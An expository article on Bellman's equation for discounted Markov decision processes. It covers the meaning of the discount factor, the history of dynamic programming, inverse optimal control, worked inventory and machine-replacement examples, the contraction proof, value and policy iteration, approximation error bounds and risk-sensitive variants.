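# Bellman's Equation and the Optimal Policy: What a Policy Is Assumed to Optimise

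## Decisions over time, costs and policies

Stochastic control is the branch of applied mathematics that studies an agent acting repeatedly in a partly random world. The agent may be a person, a firm or a piece of software. Each action affects both the cost the agent incurs now and the situation it faces next. In the discounted version of the problem, the agent minimises the expected sum of its costs, with later costs counting for less. Bellman's equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the lowest cost the agent can achieve from each situation, and the best action in each situation follows from it. Engineers use the equation to design controllers. Economists and computer scientists also use it to infer costs from behaviour. They assume that the behaviour they observe solves a problem of this kind, then work out which costs would make it the solution. How much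 they learn depends on whether that assumption is true.

### The parts of the problem

A shopkeeper sells one kind of spare part. Every evening, the shopkeeper counts the parts on the shelf and decides how many to order for the next morning. One customer comes on half of all days, wanting one part, and nobody comes on the other days. A delivery costs 4 whatever its size, each part on the shelf overnight costs 1 in storage, and a customer who leaves empty-handed costs 6 in lost profit.

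The state, written $s$, is everything about the present situation that affects future costs and transitions. Here it is the evening count of parts on the shelf. The action $a$ is the number of parts to order. The transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, with two parts on the shelf and no order, tomorrow's count is either two or one, each with probability one half. The stage cost $g(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ for one period, averaged over any randomness. With an empty shelf and no order, the stage cost is 3, because there is a one-half chance of losing a sale, which costs 6.

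A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Order two when the shelf is empty, otherwise nothing" is a policy. (Economists also use the word for taxes and other government measures, which have nothing to do with this sense.) Each policy has a cost-to-go function, the expected discounted cost from a state onward:

$$J_\pi(s)=E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,g(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

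$E_\pi$ denotes the average over chance outcomes while the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a cost once for each period of delay. The states, actions, transition probabilities, stage costs and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, or MDP.

With $\gamma=0.9$ it is easy to compare a few policies from an empty shelf. A shopkeeper who never orders loses 3 a day on average, for a total of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which comes to 30. Ordering one part whenever the shelf is empty takes two equations, because the count then moves between zero and one:

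$$J(0)=4+0.9\cdot\tfrac12\,[J(0)+J(1)],\qquad J(1)=1+0.9\cdot\tfrac12\,[J(0)+J(1)]$$

They give $J(0)=26.5$. Ordering two at a time brings the figure down to 21.55, and ordering three raises it again to about 23.5.

The lowest achievable cost-to-go is $J^*(s)=\min_\pi J_\pi(s)$, and an optimal policy is one that attains it in every state. Bellman's equation is the condition that $J^*$ in each state equals the least possible sum of present cost and discounted expected $J^*$ of the next state:

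$$J^*(s)=\min_a\Big[g(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,J^*(s')\Big]$$

Engineers tend to write the problem with costs, while economists and machine learning researchers tend to use rewards. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, $r=-g$. The expected discounted reward, called the value function $V$, is therefore $-J$, so any policy that minimises $J$ also maximises $V$.

### What the discount factor stands for

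A cost $t$ periods away has a present weight of $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a cost of 100 due in ten periods counts as $100\times0.9^{10}$, or about 35. At 0.99 it counts as about 90, and at 0.5 as roughly 0.1.

Discounting is mathematically convenient because if no stage cost exceeds $M$, the infinite discounted sum cannot exceed $M/(1-\gamma)$. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) rightly treats this as a poor justification, since it doesn't explain what $\gamma$ means. The paper instead interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process ends in each period, whatever the agent does. A cost ten periods away is then incurred only if the process lasts that long, which has a probability of 35% at $\gamma=0.9$. Engineering values of $\gamma$ are far closer to 1. For a controller that acts once an hour on a plant with a 70% chance of lasting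 twenty years, $\gamma$ is the 175,200th root of 0.7, or about 0.999998.

The discount factor $\gamma$ can also come from an interest rate. In QuantEcon's *Prelude*, a textbook chapter by the economists Thomas Sargent and John Stachurski, a firm's manager discounts profits by $1/(1+i)$, where $i$ is the interest rate per period. A rate of 5% gives a factor of 0.952, and a rate of about 11% gives a factor of 0.9. The discount factor may instead express impatience. In the lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs*, someone who is indifferent between 1 dollar today and 1.11 dollars tomorrow has a daily discount factor of 1/1.11, or about 0.9.

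These readings can also be combined. With 5% interest and a 2% chance of breakdown, the discount factor is $0.98/1.05$, or 0.933. Only the combined discount factor enters the objective, so the optimal policy is the same whatever produced it, and an observer cannot tell from the policy alone whether the agent is impatient, in debt or working with a fragile machine. The difference shows only when conditions change. For example, a fall in interest rates should change the borrower's behaviour but not that of an agent who is merely impatient.

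### Bellman, Howard and Blackwell

In the summer of 1949 Bellman, then at Stanford, was consulting for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. A colleague there, Ed Paxson, suggested that he work on multistage decision processes. Bellman describes what followed in excerpts from his autobiography, which Dreyfus published as *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002).

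In one early problem, an owner has two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each day the owner sends the machine into one of the mines, where it either digs out a fixed fraction of the remaining gold or breaks beyond repair, with different odds in each mine. The owner wants as much gold as possible, on average, before the machine breaks. The best rule is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of expected gold from the next dig to the chance of losing the machine. Bellman was struck that the answer was easier to state as an action than as a formula for the total gold. He came to think of a solution as "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do; a policy".

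In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), Bellman argued that a decision-maker only needs to know what to do in the current state, provided that the same is true at every later stage. What he called the classical approach instead lists every possible sequence of decisions and picks the best, but that list soon becomes unmanageable and is close to useless when outcomes are random. *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) applied Bellman's approach to a factory machine with several parts that can fail. The state records how many items the machine has produced since each part was last examined, and the problem is to find the inspection and replacement policy with the lowest expected cost per item. Bellman used no discount factor, so total cost grows without limit as production continues, and he studied its rate of growth.

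Ronald Howard studied these problems in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958), and gave a practical method for solving them in a 1960 book. The discounted problem in its present form, with finitely many states and actions and a weight of $\beta^n$ on income $n$ days ahead, appears in the abstract of a 1962 paper by the statistician David Blackwell, which Celebratio Mathematica reproduces. In the abstract, Blackwell credits Howard's book with the solution. The abstract predates the 1965 Blackwell paper that some accounts, including *Infinite horizon MDPs*, credit with the idea of discounting in MDPs.

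### What the formulation assumes of an agent

Bellman did not think real decisions generally fit the mathematics. In the excerpts Dreyfus chose, Bellman observed that control theory tacitly assumes a known objective, known cause and effect, and exactly measurable state variables, but that "none of these assumptions are uniformly valid". For the discounted problem, there are six assumptions.

1. The agent sees a sufficient state. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* take the idea from mechanics, where the positions and momenta of a system predict its motion and its earlier history adds nothing. If the shopkeeper's deliveries took three days, the count on the shelf would no longer suffice, and the state would have to include the orders on their way.

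2. The agent knows the transition probabilities. A shopkeeper who believes that customers come on nine days out of ten, when they come on five, may order perfectly sensibly for a shop that does not exist. To an outsider who knows the true odds, the same orders would suggest a strange horror of losing a customer.

3. Costs add up over time. What one period costs depends on that period's state and action, and the total is a weighted sum. A run of three bad days is no worse than three bad days apart, apart from the discounting, unless the state keeps a record of the run.

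4. Discounting is exponential, with the same $\gamma$ for every period of delay. QuantEcon's chapter calls a constant factor restrictive even for firms, because market interest rates move a great deal. There is a further reason for the assumption, which *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) attributes to the economist Robert Strotz: only constant exponential discounting guarantees that an agent will still want tomorrow what it plans today.

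5. Only the expected total matters. A certain cost of 10 and a coin toss between 0 and 20 are equally good. The costs need not be in money, so a dislike of large losses within a single period can go into $g$. A dislike of variation in the total cannot. Bellman's reason for using an average in 1954 was modest: once outcomes are random, a policy has no single return to maximise, and one has to agree on some way of scoring it. Managers may well prefer another score. In QuantEcon's example of a firm whose manager subtracts a penalty for variance, the best plan may be to follow one policy today and a different one from tomorrow on, and tomorrow the manager would want to go back on it.

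6. The agent actually carries out the minimisation. With ten states and three actions in each there are 59,049 deterministic policies, and with fifty states there are about $7\times10^{23}$. Bellman's equation spares a computer the enumeration, but that is no evidence that a shopkeeper or a bus company finds the same answer. John Rust, an economist who has spent much of his career on such inferences, made the question the title of a 1992 working paper: *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality*.

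An engineer can design a controller so that several of these assumptions are true, but any of them may be false when the agent is a person.

### From costs to policy, and back

The forward problem is to find the optimal policy from known costs, and the inverse problem is to infer the costs from an observed policy. In the inverse problem, the observer has records of states and actions, knows the transition probabilities or estimates them separately, and looks for costs that would explain the recorded behaviour. Control engineers call this inverse optimal control, economists call it structural estimation, and machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Inferring the costs always requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed map from the agent's costs to the policy it follows. The simplest such model is that the agent follows an optimal policy and all six assumptions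 hold.

Consider an observer who knows everything about the shop except the price of a delivery, and who sees that the shopkeeper orders two parts whenever the shelf is empty and none otherwise. Solving the forward problem for different delivery prices shows that this policy is optimal for any price between 2 and about 6.4. The records narrow the price down to that range, and more years of records would not narrow it further. An observer who knew less beforehand could infer even less. Doubling every cost leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and if all costs were zero, every policy would be optimal, so zero costs are consistent with any records. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether unlimited data on behaviour would single out one value of the unknown quantity.

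Someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour does not need to infer the preferences behind it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economic and machine learning work on the inverse problem. It distinguishes inferring preferences from imitation learning, which fits a rule to pairs of states and actions without assuming that the actions are good. For the shop, the copied rule is "two when empty", and it predicts perfectly as long as nothing changes.

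If the supplier raises the delivery price by 5, the copied rule still predicts an order of two parts. The explanation predicts that the shopkeeper will stop ordering, because the new price lies between 7 and 11.4, and ordering nothing is cheapest at any price in that range. The observer can therefore make a definite prediction without knowing the exact original price. The response to a rise of 1 would be harder to predict, because some of the prices that fit the old records would then imply ordering two parts, some three and some none.

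Economists take on the inverse problem mainly to make predictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data offer little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same owners would behave under other taxes. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol leaves most Danes better off, raises more revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. In machine learning, the aim is more often to train a new agent for a task whose reward nobody can write down. Scrambling an egg, for example, has no obvious reward like a win in chess, so a demonstration may be the best available statement of what people want.

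The Danish result comes from simulation, and it holds only to the extent that Danish car owners choose as the model assumes. The shop example has the same weakness. A shopkeeper who has always ordered two parts out of habit leaves the same records as one who follows the optimal policy. When the price rises by 5, the habitual shopkeeper still orders two, so an observer who only copied the rule predicts the order correctly.

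## A machine that wears out: deriving the optimal policy

To judge whether the shopkeeper's habit is good, we need to know the optimal policy. Comparing a few policies suggested an answer for the shop, but Bellman's equation lets us derive the optimal policy without such trials. A problem with two states is small enough to show every step.

A factory owner has one machine, which is either good or worn. A good machine costs nothing to run and becomes worn with probability 0.5 each period. A worn machine costs 4 per period to run and stays worn. The owner can instead spend the period replacing it, which costs 8 and provides a good machine for the next period. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The owner has a choice only when the machine is worn, so only two policies assign a single action to each state: never replace the machine, and replace it whenever it is worn.

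### Splitting off the first period

Any stream of discounted costs separates into today's cost and the rest:

$$g_0+\gamma g_1+\gamma^2g_2+\dots=g_0+\gamma\,(g_1+\gamma g_2+\dots)$$

The sum in brackets is the same kind of total, seen from tomorrow. For an agent who follows a policy $\pi$ throughout, its expected value is the cost-to-go of tomorrow's state, so

$$J_\pi(s)=g(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,J_\pi(s')$$

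The cost-to-go is $x$ for a good machine and $y$ for a worn one. If the owner never replaces the machine, then $y=4+0.9y$, so $y=40$, and $x=0.9(\tfrac12x+\tfrac12y)$, so $x=32.73$.

The same split works for the lowest achievable cost. Suppose the owner has chosen today's action and finds the machine in state $s'$ tomorrow. Given the state, the past no longer matters, and the owner again faces an endless run of periods with the same costs and the same odds. The least the owner can expect to pay from then on is $J^*(s')$. Only today's action remains to be chosen, and choosing it well gives Bellman's equation. For the machine it reads

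$$x=0.45x+0.45y,\qquad y=\min\{4+0.9y,\;8+0.9x\}$$

The left-hand equation gives $x = 9y/11$. If running the worn machine were cheaper, $y$ would be 40 and $x$ would be 32.73. But replacing it would then cost $8+0.9\times32.73$, or 37.45, which is less than 40, so running cannot be cheaper. If replacing is cheaper, $y$ is 30.34 and $x$ is 24.83. Running would then cost $4+0.9\times30.34$, or 31.31, which is more than 30.34, as required. The owner should therefore replace a worn machine at once.

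Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, derives the equation in much the same way and describes the argument as somewhat informal. The argument assumes that one plan can achieve the lowest cost from every possible next state. It also leaves open whether the equation has other solutions, which would be useless as measures of cost. With two states, one can check this by hand, but the general case requires a proof.

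### Why there is exactly one solution

The Bellman operator $T$ takes any assignment $J$ of costs to tomorrow's states and returns the lowest costs that this implies for today's:

$$(TJ)(s)=\min_a\Big[g(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)J(s')\Big]$$

For the machine, $T(x,y)=(0.45x+0.45y,\ \min\{4+0.9y,\,8+0.9x\})$. Bellman's equation is $TJ^*=J^*$, so $J^*$ is a fixed point of $T$. The proof uses two properties of $T$ that follow directly from its definition.

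The operator is monotone, meaning that if $J\le J'$ in every state, then $TJ\le TJ'$ in every state. Higher costs tomorrow cannot make any action cheaper today, because $T$ multiplies them by $\gamma$ and by probabilities, none of which is negative. Adding the same constant $c$ to $J$ in every state raises $TJ$ by $\gamma c$ in every state, because the probabilities of tomorrow's states add up to one.

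Now take any two cost assignments $J$ and $J'$, and let $c$ be the largest gap between them in any state. Mathematicians call this gap the distance in the maximum norm and write it $\|J-J'\|$. By the choice of $c$,

$$J'-c\;\le\;J\;\le\;J'+c$$

Applying $T$ to all three parts preserves the order, because $T$ is monotone, and it shrinks the constant:

$$TJ'-\gamma c\;\le\;TJ\;\le\;TJ'+\gamma c$$

So $\|TJ-TJ'\|\le\gamma\|J-J'\|$, which makes $T$ a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below one. Russo's *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization* (2023) and the lecture slides *Dynamic Programming Lecture #15* both prove the property this way.

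Rawat and Rust state the contraction property for the Euclidean norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, but it fails in that norm even for the machine. The points $(0,0)$ and $(1,4)$ are 4.12 apart, and $T$ sends them to $(0,4)$ and $(2.25,7.6)$, which are 4.25 apart. In the maximum norm, the distance shrinks from 4 to 3.6, by a factor of 0.9. Rawat and Rust's error doesn't affect their conclusion that the equation has a unique solution, but the choice of norm becomes important when people approximate $J^*$.

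The contraction property implies that Bellman's equation has exactly one solution. Start from any $J_0$ and apply $T$ repeatedly, setting $J_{k+1}=TJ_k$. Each change is at most $\gamma$ times the one before, so the sum of the changes converges by comparison with the geometric series $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, and the sequence has a limit. Applying $T$ to this limit leaves it unchanged, so the limit solves Bellman's equation. If there were two solutions at distance $d$, applying $T$ would bring them within $\gamma d$ of each other. But $T$ leaves both unchanged, so $d\le\gamma d$, and since $\gamma<1$, $d$ must be zero.

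The argument fails without discounting. With $\gamma=1$, the left-hand equation for the machine becomes $x=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12y$, so $x=y$. The other equation then requires $y$ to equal the smaller of $y+4$ and $y+8$, which no number satisfies. This is to be expected when undiscounted costs continue for ever. In other undiscounted problems, the equation has more than one solution. Bertsekas devotes a large part of the book to such cases.

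### Why the solution is the lowest cost

So far $J^*$ is only the unique solution of an equation. To see that no policy can cost less, take any policy $\pi$. Its cost-to-go satisfies the equation for $\pi$, in which today's action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. Minimising over today's action instead can only lower the right-hand side, so $J_\pi\ge TJ_\pi$. Because $T$ is monotone, applying it again gives $TJ_\pi\ge T^2J_\pi$, and so on down:

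$$J_\pi\;\ge\;TJ_\pi\;\ge\;T^2J_\pi\;\ge\;\dots\;\to\;J^*$$

A randomised policy cannot do better, because an average of several actions' costs is never below the smallest of them. Changing the rule over time, for instance by replacing worn machines only in every other period, does not help either. To show this, Russo splits the costs at period $m$. The costs up to that point total at least the best possible total for $m$ periods, which is $T^m$ applied to zero. If no stage cost exceeds $M$ in size, the remaining periods can lower the total by at most $\gamma^mM/(1-\gamma)$. As $m$ grows, the best $m$-period total approaches $J^*$ and this bound approaches zero, so the plan cannot cost less than $J^*$.

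We now show which policies attain $J^*$. The operator $T_\pi$ uses the action of $\pi$ in place of the minimum. Like $T$, it is a contraction, and its only fixed point is $J_\pi$. If $\pi$ attains the minimum in Bellman's equation in every state, then $T_\pi J^*=TJ^*=J^*$. So $J^*$ is a fixed point of $T_\pi$, which gives $J_\pi=J^*$, and $\pi$ is optimal. Conversely, if $\pi$ is optimal, then $J_\pi=J^*$. It follows that $T_\pi J^*=T_\pi J_\pi=J_\pi=J^*=TJ^*$, so $\pi$ attains the minimum in every state. A policy that uses one rule throughout is therefore optimal exactly when it attains the minimum in every state. If several actions tie for the minimum, each is optimal.

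Contraction ensures that the equation has a unique solution, and monotonicity ensures that no policy has a lower cost than that solution. Bertsekas gives a two-state example of a contraction that is not monotone, in which one of the actions in state 1 has a cost of minus $\gamma$ times the cost in state 2. Choosing a higher-cost action in state 2 can then lower the cost in state 1. The solution is still unique, but some policies have a lower cost in state 1. This cannot happen with ordinary costs, because a higher cost tomorrow never lowers today's total.

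### Value iteration

The proof that a solution exists also gives a method for finding it. Value iteration starts with any costs, usually zero, and applies $T$ repeatedly until they barely change.

| Step | Good | Worn | Cheaper action when worn | Worn minus good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | run | 4 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 7.60 | run | 5.80 |
| 3 | 4.23 | 9.62 | replace | 5.39 |
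| 4 | 6.23 | 11.81 | replace | 5.57 |
| 5 | 8.12 | 13.61 | replace | 5.49 |
| Limit | 24.83 | 30.34 | replace | 5.52 |

The row for step $k$ gives the lowest expected cost for an owner who will close the factory after $k$ periods, when the machine will be worth nothing. With two periods left, running a worn machine costs $4+0.9\times4$, or 7.6, while replacing it costs 8. With three periods left, running costs $4+0.9\times7.6$, or 10.84, while replacing costs only $8+0.9\times1.8$, or 9.62, because the new machine has time to earn back its price. An owner with a closing date should therefore stop replacing machines in the last two periods. If there is no closing date, the remaining horizon is the same in every period, so a single unchanging rule is enough.

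The error shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ at every step. If the iteration starts from zero, the largest error after $k$ steps is at most $0.9^k\times30.34$, which guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 after 77 steps. For this machine, it takes 76. Bertsekas shows that $\|J-J^*\|\le\|TJ-J\|/(1-\gamma)$, which bounds the error without requiring $J^*$. For example, the largest change between steps 3 and 4 is 2.19, so the costs at step 3 are within 21.9 of $J^*$. The actual error is 20.7.

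When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the method is very slow. The hourly controller with a discount factor of about 0.999998 would need some 340,000 steps to be sure of halving the error.

Value iteration often finds a good policy long before its cost estimates are accurate. In the table, the action that looks cheaper is the right one from step 3 on, when the estimates are still off by more than 20. But there is no general limit on how long the right action can take to appear. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) shows by an example that the number of steps can grow arbitrarily fast with the size of the problem. The machine shows the same delay when the two actions cost nearly the same. If a replacement costs 10.5 instead of 8, replacing is still optimal but first comes out cheaper at step 8. At a price of 10.545 this happens at step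 13, and prices even closer to the point of indifference can delay it by any number of steps.

### Policy iteration

Howard's method works on policies instead. It computes the full cost-to-go of the current policy, then finds the action in each state that would give the lowest total cost if the agent took it once and followed the current policy afterwards. These actions make up the next policy.

Under the starting policy, "never replace", the costs are 32.73 and 40. In the worn state, running for one more period and then following the old policy costs $4+0.9\times40$, which is again 40. Replacing once and then following the old policy costs $8+0.9\times32.73$, or 37.45, so the new policy is to replace in the worn state. Its costs are 24.83 and 30.34. Replacing a worn machine still costs less than running it, 30.34 against 31.31, so no further change helps and the method stops after one improvement.

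A single replacement saves 2.55, but replacing the machine every time it wears out saves 9.66. By monotonicity, the full change is never worse than the single one. If $\pi'$ is the new policy, then $T_{\pi'}J_\pi=TJ_\pi\le J_\pi$, and applying $T_{\pi'}$ repeatedly can only lower the left-hand side, which converges to $J_{\pi'}$. When no action improves on the current policy, $J_\pi=TJ_\pi$, and the policy is optimal. The method must end because there are finitely many policies and it never returns to one it has improved on.

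Each round takes more computation than a step of value iteration. Rawat and Rust count on the order of $|S|^3$ arithmetic operations to find the cost-to-go of a policy for $|S|$ states, against $|A||S|^2$ for a step of value iteration with $|A|$ actions. But a few rounds usually suffice, even when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration is strongly polynomial, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than some power of the number of states and actions, however many digits the costs and probabilities have. But *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially when the discount factor may vary from problem to problem, even in problems with no randomness.

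There is another route to $J^*$, through linear programming, the problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Any $J$ with $J\le TJ$ lies at or below $J^*$, by the same chain of inequalities as before, run upwards. So $J^*$ is the largest $J$ of this kind, and for the machine it solves the problem of maximising $x+y$ subject to

$$x\le0.45x+0.45y,\qquad y\le4+0.9y,\qquad y\le8+0.9x$$

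*An Analysis of Primal-Dual Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2016) still listed as an open question whether any strongly polynomial method exists for discounted problems in general. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one of several AI-driven results described in Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the methods known since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method could need more operations when the numbers in the problem took more digits to write down. The discount factor is one of those numbers. Since every finite discounted problem is a linear program, the new algorithm answers the 2016 question for every value of $\gamma$.

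### When it pays to replace

With other prices the owner might do better to keep the worn machine. Let $c$ be the cost of running it for one period and $R$ the cost of a replacement. Under "never replace", the cost-to-go is $y=c/(1-\gamma)$ for a worn machine and $x=\gamma y/(2-\gamma)$ for a good one. A replacement improves on this policy, or at least equals it, when $R+\gamma x\le y$. Substituting for $x$ and $y$ gives

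$$R\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\frac{\gamma^2}{2-\gamma}\right)=\frac{c\,(1-\gamma)(2+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(2-\gamma)}$$

and the factor $1-\gamma$ cancels. Replacing is optimal exactly when

$$\frac{R}{c}\;\le\;\frac{2+\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the limit is 2.64, so with a running cost of 4 the owner should pay up to about 10.55 for a new machine. An owner who ignores the future, with $\gamma=0$, replaces the worn machine only if that costs no more than running it for one period. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the limit rises to 3, because a very patient owner compares average costs per period. If the owner replaces the machine whenever it wears out, each cycle lasts three periods on average, two in good condition and one for the replacement. Replacing therefore costs $R/3$ per period, while running the worn machine costs $c$, and the two are equal when $R=3c$.

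We can also read the rule as a condition on the owner's patience, $\gamma$. In the example $R/c$ is 2, so the inequality holds when $\gamma$ is at least 2/3. An owner with $\gamma=0.6$ facing the same prices would run the worn machine forever. Someone who watches an owner replace worn machines learns only that the inequality holds, as with the shopkeeper's delivery price. Economists face the same limitation when they infer costs from replacement records.

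### One number per state

Bellman's equation summarises all the owner's possible future sequences of breakdowns and replacements in one number for each state. An owner who knows that $x=24.83$ and $y=30.34$ can make the best decision today by looking only as far ahead as tomorrow.

Replacing a worn machine costs 4 more today than running it, but it means starting tomorrow with a good machine instead of a worn one, which is worth $0.9\times(30.34-24.83)$, or 4.97 in today's terms. The benefit exceeds the extra cost by 0.97. This is also the difference between the two actions' Q-values in the worn state, which are 31.31 for running and 30.34 for replacing. A Q-value is the expected discounted total from taking a given action now and following a stated policy afterwards, here the optimal one.

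The decision depends only on the difference between $y$ and $x$. If both were 100 higher, both Q-values would rise by 90 and the owner would make the same choice. Rawat and Rust point out that a solver can therefore find the right policy even if it gets the overall level of the cost-to-go badly wrong. In the table, the difference between worn and good is within 0.03 of its final value by step 5, while both costs are still almost 17 too low. The final difference, 5.52, is also the most the owner should pay to have a worn machine turned into a good one immediately.

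### Too many states

Keeping one number per state helps much only if there are not too many states. Suppose the factory has twenty machines and one crew, which can replace a single machine per period. If each machine had its own crew, the problem would split into twenty separate one-machine problems. With a shared crew, the owner has to decide which machine to replace first, so the state must record the condition of all twenty. That makes $2^{20}$ states, or just over a million, and each additional machine doubles the number. By Rawat and Rust's formula, a single step of value iteration then takes about 23 trillion operations, unless the solver exploits the fact that most transitions are impossible.

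Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. It is just as severe for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or mileage. Solvers usually replace each of them by a grid of values, and a grid with 100 points for each of five quantities has ten billion states. Cleverer methods cannot remove the difficulty in general. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis from 1989 that covers every possible algorithm. For problems with $d_s$ continuous state variables and $d_c$ continuous choice variables, the work needed in the worst case to find the optimal value to within $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

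$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s+d_c}$$

With one choice variable, halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by 8 if there is one state variable and by 2,048 if there are five. The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming does not help either, because its running time depends on the number of states, which is the source of the difficulty.

The lower bound concerns the worst case, and particular problems may have structure that makes them easier. When there are only a few actions, most of the computation goes into averaging over tomorrow's states, which Rust proposed in 1997 to do by random sampling. How widely that works is still disputed. The more common approach is to approximate the costs with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and fit it so that it comes close to satisfying Bellman's equation.

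### Acting on a wrong cost-to-go

An agent with an approximate cost-to-go $\tilde J$ can still choose the action that looks cheapest according to it. If $\tilde J$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, the resulting policy costs at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

more than the optimum in any state. The reason is that the agent misjudges the future after each action by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. It may flatter the action it chooses by that much and do the same injustice to the best one, so a single decision loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The agent can repeat the mistake in every period, and the discounted sum of these losses is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is $18\varepsilon$, and at 0.99 it is $198\varepsilon$.

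Bertsekas calls the bound "not very reassuring" when the discount factor is close to 1, and shows with a two-state example that it cannot be improved. The machine problem can also produce a loss close to the bound. Suppose the owner believes that a good machine has a cost-to-go of 25.37 and a worn one 29.80. Both figures are within 0.55 of the true values, an error of about 2%. Running the worn machine then appears to cost 30.82 and replacing it 30.83, so the owner keeps running it forever. The true cost of doing so is 40, compared with 30.34 under the optimal policy. The loss is 9.66, just under the bound of 9.9.

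Such a loss requires errors in opposite directions. If the owner overestimated both figures by 10, the bound would be 180 but the actual loss would be zero. Planning further ahead lowers the bound. Bertsekas proves that an agent who plans $m$ periods at a time, carries out the whole plan and then makes a new one loses at most $2\gamma^m\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^m)$, provided the planning is exact. When $\gamma=0.9$, planning ten periods at a time instead of one reduces the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ from 18 to about 1.07.

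All this assumes that the approximation is reasonably close, and fitting a formula to Bellman's equation does not guarantee that. Another of Bertsekas's examples has two states, both of which lead to state 2, and no costs, so $J^*$ is zero in both. Estimates are restricted to the form $(r,2r)$, which includes the correct answer $(0,0)$. Each round applies $T$ and then picks the pair of this form that fits the result best by least squares. From $(1,2)$, with $\gamma=0.9$ and equal weight on both states, $T$ gives $(1.8,1.8)$ and the best fit is $(1.08,2.16)$. The estimates keep growing by 8% every round. $T$ does reduce the largest error, from 2 to 1.8, but least squares minimises distance in the Euclidean norm, and the fit raises the largest error to 2.16.

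An agent may also lack the transition probabilities that $T$ requires. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the Q-values from experience instead. After each period, the agent adds the cost it paid to the discounted estimate for the state it reached, and moves its estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards that sum. Rawat and Rust report that the estimates converge to the true Q-values if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An owner who never replaces a machine will never find out that replacing is cheaper, so a learner must keep taking actions that it rates as inferior. Its recorded actions therefore differ from those of an optimal policy, even if its estimates are nearly perfect.

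### Bellman equations without discounted expected cost

The proof uses only the facts that the operator is monotone and that it shrinks a constant shift by the factor $\gamma$. It does not require the future to enter as an average, and operators that reflect other attitudes to risk also satisfy both conditions.

An owner who prepares for the worst counts the most expensive of tomorrow's possible states, as if an opponent chose it. Bertsekas includes problems of this kind in the same theory. For the machine, the equations become

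$$x=0.9\max\{x,y\},\qquad y=\min\{4+0.9y,\;8+0.9x\}$$

with the solution $x=36$ and $y=40$. Replacing would cost $8+0.9\times36$, or 40.4, so the cautious owner keeps the worn machine. That may seem surprising, but the costs of a worn machine are certain, while a new one could wear out after its first period, and this owner assumes that it will.

Between the average and the worst case lies a whole family of risk-sensitive owners, who replace the average of tomorrow's cost-to-go by

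$$\frac1\theta\ln\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\theta J(s')}$$

A larger $\theta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. The expression approaches the ordinary average as $\theta$ approaches zero, and the worst case as $\theta$ grows without limit. It rises when $J$ rises, and adding a constant to $J$ adds the same constant to the expression, so the proof carries over unchanged. The owner replaces the machine only when $\theta$ is below about 1.4. Hansen and Sargent were among the first to use a criterion of this type, in a control problem in 1995, according to *Stochastic dynamic programming under recursive Epstein-Zin preferences* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2024).

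Jaśkiewicz and Nowak themselves study preferences that the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed in 1989, which are now standard in work on asset prices. In terms of rewards, lifetime value follows the recursion

$$V_t=\Big[(1-\gamma)\,u_t^{1-\rho}+\gamma\,M(V_{t+1})^{1-\rho}\Big]^{\frac1{1-\rho}},\qquad M(V)=\big(E[V^{1-\alpha}]\big)^{\frac1{1-\alpha}}$$

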